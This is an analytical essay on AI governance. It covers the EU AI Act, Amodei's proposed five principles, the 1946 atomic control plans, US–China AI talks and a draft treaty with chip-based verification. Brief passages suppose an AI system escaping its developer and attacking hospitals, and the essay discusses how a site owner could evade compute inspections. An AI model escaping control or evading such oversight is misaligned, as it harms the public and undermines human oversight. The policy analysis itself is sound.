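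These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, compared with $1 million in California. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

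But the Act mainly regulates products. It applies when a company puts a model on the European market, and it largely exempts research and development before that point. A company could train a dangerous model in Texas, use it to build a stronger one and never offer either to Europeans. The Commission would then have little power over the company, even though an accident could harm Europeans.

Worries about competitiveness have shaped the Act from the start. In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing it, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had warned that strict rules would hold back European developers. Negotiators mostly rejected the three governments' proposal. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and the Commission refused.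 That September, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank who had written a report for the Commission on Europe's economic weakness, called for a pause in the next stage of the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. In February it had announced that it would withdraw a planned law to help people sue over harm from AI. These changes support the claim that competition between states makes governments loosen their rules. But the Commission left in place the duties for models with systemic risk, which bear most directly on catastrophe. This may be because those duties fall mostly on American companies, so Europe gives up little by keeping them.

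### Five principles for a stronger law

Amodei's November essay proposed rules that would reach inside the laboratories. Amodei wants legislation for companies at or near the frontier to include five elements:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test each model for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government can block a release or an internal training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
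3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of employees check each company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits for a set period before it uses a much stronger model to develop later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency stops a company from training or deploying a model that passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

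Amodei had also considered a cap on the compute that companies use for capability research. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh notes that the second and fifth principles together come close to a license to train. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would let people sue companies even if they have complied with it.

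A law like this would provide inspectors and the power to stop a company, both of which the White House accord lacked. It would also give that power to whoever runs the government. In February 2026, the administration punished Anthropic for refusing unrestricted military use of its models. Officials who could block training runs would have a much stronger threat. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help only if courts could overrule the agency quickly, because a company could lose its competitive position during an unlawful delay of even a few months.

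Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. On the day the essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published their own, which called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce these limits. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI by calling for a binding law. No bill containing all five principles is yet before Congress, so neither company has had to take a position on a specific law that would slow it down.

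### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this debate concentrates too much on the models themselves. They agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they believe its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. For example, a model might design a new drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. They criticize AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, and note that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption when they focus on slowing AI down.

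They would reform the institutions that AI depends on and strengthen society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defense. Resilience means limiting the damage that AI can do even after a dangerous model exists. For example, hospitals could fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them, and laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders. These measures work regardless of who built the model. This matters if capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, because one country's licensing rules for training would not cover models built elsewhere.

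The two approaches are partly compatible. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, and Amodei also wants faster drug approval with more use of computer simulation. They differ most over recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Anthropic's experiment with weak supervision fits this pattern, because the agents did very well after people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

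Those results are for today's models, and the gap may close. Resilience also works better against some dangers than others. It could keep a serious cyberattack from becoming a disaster, but it offers much less protection against an AI system that can find weaknesses faster than people can fix them. A government that thinks such a system is possible has reason both to build resilience and to control AI training.

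### What polls show about superintelligence

Most polls are about AI in general. The Council on Foreign Relations cites polling in which 26 percent of US voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 percent had negative ones. A few polls have covered superintelligence. In the fall of 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults and reported that 64 percent thought "superhuman" AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group Control AI. Sixty percent favored outlawing the development of AI models "smarter" than humans, and 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

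These majorities are large, but campaigners for strict limits commissioned both polls, and the wording affects how the results should be read. The American figure of 64 percent combines people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe with people who never want it. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, and support might fall if a question mentioned slower medical progress or the possibility that China would develop superintelligence first. The polls are good evidence that most people dislike the current approach, but weaker evidence of what they would choose instead, especially if they had time to hear the arguments, as members of a citizens' assembly do.

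### People without a vote, and voters without leverage

Even if Congress and the EU did everything their voters wanted, they would represent fewer than one in ten of the world's people. A Nigerian or an Indonesian who would die in the same catastrophe has no vote in American or European elections, so neither government can satisfy the all-affected principle. American and European laws may protect people elsewhere, because a model made safer under those laws is safer wherever people use it. But a government that answers only to its own voters has little reason to weigh the risks to foreigners against jobs at home or a lead over China.

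The votes of citizens who do have them could also come to matter less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes out of their wages, staff the army and the civil service, and can strike. If AI takes over this work, a government could get its revenue from AI companies and its services from machines, and would lose much less by ignoring the public. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

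People could lose power this way without any AI system rebelling. Each company replaces workers because its rivals do, and each government accepts this because it needs a strong economy. The changes reinforce one another, since companies that earn more from AI can spend more on politics and win rules that help them automate further. Elections may continue throughout, which would make the loss of power hard to notice. Amodei describes the same problem in the military, where human soldiers may refuse an unlawful order but a fully automated drone army could obey it.

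Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer a reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Kapoor and colleagues build on. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, with more and more people working to direct and supervise it. Workers who control the machines would keep much of their bargaining power, and governments would have time to adapt. This depends on AI continuing to need human supervisors. If unsupervised systems become cheaper and more reliable, the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe will push companies to remove the supervisors too.

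A simpler objection is that legal rights can outlast economic usefulness. Retirees cannot strike and mostly do not serve in armies, yet politicians are reluctant to cut pensions because retirees vote. But retirees live among workers whom the government still needs and who expect to retire themselves. No democracy has yet had to protect a population that was almost entirely unnecessary to its economy and army, so citizens who want such protection have good reason to secure it while governments still depend on them.

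## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

AI companies answer to customers and investors, but governments ran the race for the atomic bomb. The US government built the first bombs in secret during the Second World War. In August 1945, after two of them destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Joseph Stalin ordered a crash program to catch up. The Soviet Union was afraid of a rival that already had the bomb. It had no private arms makers, so profit can't explain its haste. States can therefore race without a market, as we would expect from Alexander's argument about multipolar traps.

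In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed ending the nuclear arms race by creating a world authority for atomic energy. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, offered to give them up. No government with sole possession of such a weapon had made that offer before. The negotiations failed within a year.

### An authority that would own the mines

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to propose controls. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal agency that built dams and power stations, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three business executives. After seven weeks, they published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic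 Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants first looked for a way to ban atomic weapons and enforce the ban with inspectors. They unanimously gave up on this because making reactor fuel takes much of the same work as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a country meant to do with its fuel. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant of one type would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as the meters. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists worked, and probably students too. Few able people would want such a dreary job, and nobody can look for a factory that uses a principle they have never heard of. Constantly questioning a country's good faith would also feed the suspicion that leads states to start secret programs.

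Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and few places have rich deposits of it. The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every significant source of uranium and of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. The Authority would also run the plants that enrich uranium and the reactors that make plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still operate research reactors, and later some power stations, with fuel leased from the Authority.

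Under this system, a country would commit a violation just by opening its own uranium mine, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that protection would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Proposals for an atomic-style agency for AI usually give advanced chips the role that uranium had in this plan.

The Authority would have had only token guards, so a country could easily have seized the plants on its own soil. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized its share, the others would know at once and could use similar plants on their own soil to arm themselves.

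### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), presented on June 14, kept the Authority but added swift and certain punishment for any state that broke the rules. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch wanted to remove this veto for atomic violations. He estimated that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, and warned that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

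Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) called for a ban on making or using atomic weapons, with states destroying their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto.

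*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses Stalin's cables to show that Soviet policy shifted a little that autumn. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

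On December 30, the Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten of its 12 members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko had asked again that morning for an early ban, according to a news story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, but the majority wanted the ban and the controls in a single treaty. The vote was not binding because the report still had to go to the Security Council, and Baruch could abolish the veto only with the consent of the states that held it.

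### Who gives up protection first

The two plans had similar goals on paper. They differed over who would take the first risk:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | All countries open their territory to surveyors and hand over their uranium | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | An inspection system begins work, subject to the veto |
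| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union, which has no bomb and has shown its rival where its mines and factories are | The United States, which cannot tell whether the Soviet Union is building a bomb |

Each government would have had to rely on the other's promise just when the other had the most to gain by breaking it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a completed agreement is worth 10 to each side compared with no agreement, and that a side that disarms first and is betrayed loses 30. If p is the chance that the other side keeps its word, the first mover's expected gain is 10p − 30(1 − p). It should refuse unless p is above 75 percent, and neither government trusted the other that much.

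Negotiators often get around this problem by dividing an exchange into small steps. If each side gave up a tenth of its protection at a time, the first step would risk only 3. A 23 percent chance of good faith would then justify that step, provided that a partner who matched it would also match the rest. But atomic protection was hard to divide. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, so hiding two or three would have mattered a great deal. Much of the Soviet Union's protection was secrecy, which it couldn't recover once foreigners had mapped its industry.

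The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed introducing international control in stages, starting with raw materials and ending with explosives. It assured American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point, the United States would still be in a favorable position on atomic weapons. This advantage gave the Soviet government a reason to reject the plan.

### Why the negotiations failed

One explanation for the plan's failure is Baruch's terms. Acheson later wrote that Moscow could only see the demand for punishment as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance against it. The demand also added little security, since no Security Council vote could stop other states from acting against a country that was building bombs. But even without this demand, the original plan would have required the Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries in the world, to let foreigners own its uranium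 mines and travel through its territory.

Another explanation is that Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the terms. His crash program was ten months old when Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the talks. Gromyko gave strong testimony for this explanation forty years later, when he said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. Wilson Center documents show that Stalin edited the Soviet proposals closely, but Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin thought agreement was possible or even desirable.

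The United States was also reluctant to give up its weapons. Truman refused to do so without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. American troops were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, so the bomb seemed a necessary counterweight, according to a US Department of Energy history. In July 1946, while the Commission was meeting, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

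Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They find that the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control by mid-1946. Their conclusion seems right for that year, since better terms would not have created trust, and a more trusting Stalin would still have faced a US government unwilling to disarm first. But they also warn that this is a single case, which one large shock might have changed. The plan's failure can't show that a world authority over a technology would fail, because nobody has ever set one up.

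### Inspections and treaties after 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, governments built the kind of system the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and inspects facilities that belong to states, but it does not own mines or run power plants itself.

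The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members renounce nuclear weapons, accept IAEA inspections and get access to civilian technology. Members can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Inspection has worked better than the consultants feared, though they were right about its weaknesses. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons program, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. But in 1992 the agency's measurements showed that North Korea had not declared all its plutonium. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of the difference, because many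 countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead.

The United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their own arsenals in 1972. The order of steps was less of a problem by then, because both had thousands of weapons and could give up the same thing at the same time while still deterring an attack. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. Later agreements added inspections on the ground, and the world total has fallen to about 12,000 weapons. Verification mattered, because the 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale.

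New START, the last bilateral limit on US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. But Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). In October, the Russian government saw no basis for resuming talks with Washington on strategic stability, according to *Ryabkov* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

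On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but gave no timetable. The US government wants China in any new agreement. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has always refused three-way talks on cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. China is in roughly the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946, since it is behind and does not want an agreement that keeps it behind. As of December 2026, there were no negotiations.

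This record shows that bitter enemies can make binding, verified agreements without trusting each other or answering to a common government, but not that such agreements are safe enough. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945, but it came close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a single history is too little evidence to tell whether good arrangements or good luck prevented one. The other 190 or so countries also had no say in how many warheads the two largest powers kept, though their people would have suffered in a nuclear war.

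### The case for a world authority

Albert Einstein thought controlling atomic energy alone would not be enough. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1945), he proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government with power over all military matters. He would have let the Soviet Union write the first draft of the world government's constitution, to reduce Soviet distrust. Einstein said he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more.

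The philosopher Bertrand Russell shared Einstein's goal of a world government and was willing to use force to reach it. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he wanted the United States and its allies to form the government first and then press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. This exposes a difficulty in Einstein's plan, because any one power can block a world government that requires every power's consent, but overruling that power may start the war the founders want to prevent. By 1955, when both sides had tested hydrogen bombs, Russell and Einstein were jointly appealing to governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

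The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). He defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a global dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could end arms races because it would have no rivals.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that civilization may eventually need international control of this kind to survive. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. For example, people might have found a way to make an atomic bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. If even one person in a million then wanted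 to destroy a city, thousands of people would have the means. The 1946 consultants had this danger in mind when they mentioned clay and iron.

Bostrom thinks that preventing such attacks would take extremely effective policing, possibly including constant surveillance of everyone. It would take effective global governance to deal with other black balls, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or a cheap industrial process that ruins the climate if enough countries use it. Bostrom argues that humanity keeps drawing from the urn without any way to cope with a black ball, though he doesn't claim to know that the urn contains one.

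### Tyranny, exit and mistakes

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan takes up the fear of tyranny that Einstein set aside. He argues that totalitarian states have tended to soften when a leader died and the successors saw how much better other countries were doing. The leaders of a totalitarian world government would have no other countries to compare theirs with, and nobody outside could defeat it. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. A permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe on the same scale as those a world authority is supposed to prevent.

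A world government would also leave people nowhere to flee. Einstein settled in the United States in 1933 because he could not safely return to Nazi Germany. This objection is weaker against an authority that controls only atomic energy, because people would not need to flee from it. But its powers might expand. Baruch hoped that success in controlling atomic weapons would lead to control of other weapons and then of war itself, and the world government Einstein proposed would have had the right to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority.

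Even a well-meaning authority can make a mistake that binds everyone. The 1946 consultants believed that plutonium could be "denatured", or mixed so that it would still fuel a reactor but not readily make a bomb. They planned to lease this fuel to power stations around the world. Baruch warned at the time that the public overrated this safeguard, and in 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made from plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade. If the Authority had relied on denaturing, it could have spread bomb material to dozens of countries. Barnard and colleagues did want the Authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous activities. But a single authority loses an advantage that countries have when they choose separately, which is that one country's mistake can warn the others.

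### Deudney's mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons make a world of unrestrained states too dangerous, but he does not want a world state. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he draws on republican thinkers who feared both anarchy and concentrated power. His main example is the early United States, where the states gave up the right to fight each other but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army and divided powers. Deudney calls an order whose members restrain one another without a master "negarchy". Applied to nuclear weapons, it means deep arms control that binds every state and gives no central body an arsenal. The example is also a warning, because the American union broke down in 1861 and the federal government restored it by force.

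The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was closer to Deudney's model than to a world state. Its Authority would have had no army, and the plan relied on spreading the plants among countries so that none would gain much by seizing those on its territory. The punishments Baruch added moved the plan toward a government that could overrule the great powers.

The choice between Deudney's approach and Bostrom's depends on how much warning a danger gives. The consultants' plan relied on the months a country would need to make bombs after seizing a plant, which would give other countries time to respond. Mutual restraint suits dangers of that sort. If a few people could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed, a threat to respond afterward would be useless, and preventing the harm would require some of the surveillance and central power that Deudney wants to avoid.

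## US–China talks, the United Nations and draft treaties on superintelligence

Eighty years after the atomic negotiations failed, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has accepted any limit on development. The United Nations has created two bodies on AI that give far more countries a voice but can't bind any of them. Researchers have drafted treaties that go much further and would stop or slow the race to superintelligence. Most of these plans rely on controlling AI chips.

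### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, and each government then published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses the term AI throughout.

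The two governments had already held their first AI dialogue earlier in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from both countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the trade talks for the United States, which gives the AI dialogue a senior backer and a regular forum. But the same negotiators also bargain over tariffs and investment, so either side could withhold cooperation on safety to get a better deal on something else.

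The incident channel could be useful even between rivals. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might mistake the accident for an act of war. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The Chernobyl disaster shows why such details matter. After the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to report the time, place and nature of any accident likely to spread significant radiation across their borders.

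Chinese negotiators seem to want similar rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the talks and reported that at the November session the two sides should first define a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. Even with such rules, a government can only pass on what it knows, and California's law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

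It is also unclear whether the November session took place. If it did, there is little public record of it. On October 8, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry referred a question about the date to another department, according to Beijing Daily. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the session as planned for November.

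Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would go further than the understanding between Biden and Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account contains only a general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). One outlet, BigGo Finance, reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), which appears in neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one. A rule about human involvement would also be very hard to check, since an outsider cannot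 tell from looking at a drone whether a person approved its target.

Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University explained the modest results in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also say they need AI to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

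### The United Nations' panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies by consensus in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General picks them from an open call for applications, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly report that can inform policy but not prescribe it. It has no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data, and military AI is outside its remit.

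The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The UN General Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The co-chairs end each meeting with a non-binding summary.

The United States objects to both bodies. In September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favor, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States could not block the vote because no country has a veto in the Assembly, but its opposition still matters because US companies have most of the information the panel needs.

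A panel without power can still matter if it gives governments a shared account of the danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for the UN, has done this for decades. But AI changes faster, and an annual report could easily have missed the sudden acceleration that Amodei described in 2026. The resolution helps a little by allowing the panel to brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

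The Security Council has much more power, which it can use when its five permanent members agree. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws against terrorists acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council on September 23, 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington. The Council could in principle order a limit on AI training, but the United States could veto it.

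### China's proposals for global governance

China presents itself as the defender of global rules. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, called for testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control, and giving developing countries a bigger say. It also opposed barriers that hold back other countries' AI, an obvious reference to American chip controls. In July 2024, the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI. A year later, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, and published an action plan that covers infrastructure, open-source models, shared standards and safety.

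Chinese officials repeat these themes whenever the United States acts with a smaller group. In November 2026 a reporter asked the foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. The spokeswoman answered that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed circles around it, according to China News Service. In September a spokesman had said China wants the UN to play the central role, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

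One condition for a collective decision is a forum for those affected, and these proposals would meet it better than a deal between Washington and Beijing would. They also serve Chinese interests. China is short of advanced chips, so it gains if it can persuade other countries that withholding them is unfair, and it would have influence over an organization based in Shanghai. But the American position is no less self-interested, since the United States is ahead and has the most to lose from common rules.

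The larger weakness is that none of the proposals limits how capable AI may become or provides for inspectors to enter Chinese laboratories. The initiative's emphasis on national sovereignty makes it hard to see how such inspections would work. But China has accepted intrusive inspections before. In 1997 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors visit declared chemical plants and lets members demand inspections elsewhere.

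### A draft treaty, clause by clause

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit led by Nate Soares. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the development of stronger AI until the world knows how to continue safely. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties do not trust each other, so nearly every clause is meant to help them check that a prohibition is being followed.

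| Subject | What the draft requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A ban above 10^24 computing operations, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model, and monitoring of smaller runs from 10^22 | Better methods get more out of the same computing |
| Chips | Registration and monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Owners have already spread millions of chips around the world |
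| Chip factories | Inspectors track new chips from the factory to a registered site | China is building its own chip industry |
| Research | A ban on work that makes AI more capable, cheaper to train or easier to hide | A few people can do such work privately |
| Inspection | Monitoring at registered sites, interviews, protection for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections elsewhere | Sites contain military and commercial secrets |
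| Violations | Responses from trade restrictions and sanctions to disabling the facilities | The response could start a war |

The training limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold, so every frontier company would have to stop training new models like their current ones.

The limit of 16 chips follows from simple arithmetic. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and real training achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. Sixteen chips would therefore perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days, and 10^24 in about five years. Hobbyists and small laboratories could keep clusters of that size without registering them, although such a cluster cost around half a million dollars in 2025.

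The research ban is probably the hardest clause to defend in a free country. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen worked it out independently. In 1979, the government used the current version of that law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. AI research is much harder to separate from ordinary science than bomb design, because a technique that makes training cheaper may be as useful to a hospital as to a secret laboratory. The draft therefore relies heavily on monitoring a limited number of people, by interviewing researchers and legally protecting those who report violations.

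The clause on violations would let the coalition act against countries that have not signed. This follows from the treaty's aim, because one country outside the agreement could build the superintelligence everyone else has renounced. It is also the clause that would most alarm other governments. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and a data center that has not yet harmed anyone would be weak grounds for claiming self-defense.

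Scher and colleagues believed their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that better AI could make it less effective, and the draft is now a year old. It allows existing models to stay in use, so a pause that starts now would leave many countries with models that could help a secret project.

### What an inspector could learn from chips and power

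Suppose an inspector visits a registered site with 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent efficiency, the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the site could reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in just under three days and ten times that in a month. The inspector can use the chip count to calculate the most computation a site could do, but for any large site that maximum is far above the treaty's limit.

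An electricity meter can help show how many of a site's chips are running. Each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 10,000 chips needs about 14 megawatts at full load. If the owner says that half the chips are switched off and the meter reads 13 megawatts, the owner is lying. But a site that spends the day answering customers' questions, which the treaty permits, can use nearly as much power as one training a model.

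To tell these apart, the inspector needs evidence from the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to get it in three steps:

1. Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model it is working on, in a form that reveals nothing by itself.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, which must account for the snapshots.
3. An inspector collects snapshots from a random sample of chips and reruns small parts of the training to see whether the record is true.

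Checking a small sample of chips can be enough to detect cheating. Suppose the owner secretly uses 300 of the 10,000 chips, enough to reach the limit in about three months. If the inspector checks 100 chips at random, the chance of missing all 300 is 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. The owner could lower the risk of being caught by using fewer chips, but the forbidden run would then take longer.

This works only for chips the inspector knows about. Three hundred chips in an unregistered warehouse would use about as much electricity as 350 American homes, too little to stand out from ordinary businesses. Inspectors would therefore have to find hidden chips by tracing sales, which requires extremely good records. If the world had 10 million such chips and inspectors could account for 99.9 percent, 10,000 would be missing. Imperfect records would protect much better against the largest secret runs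 than against small ones. Somebody who gathered the missing chips in one place could break the limit in three days, but would need more than nine months to reach 10^26, California's threshold, giving intelligence agencies and whistleblowers some time to discover the run.

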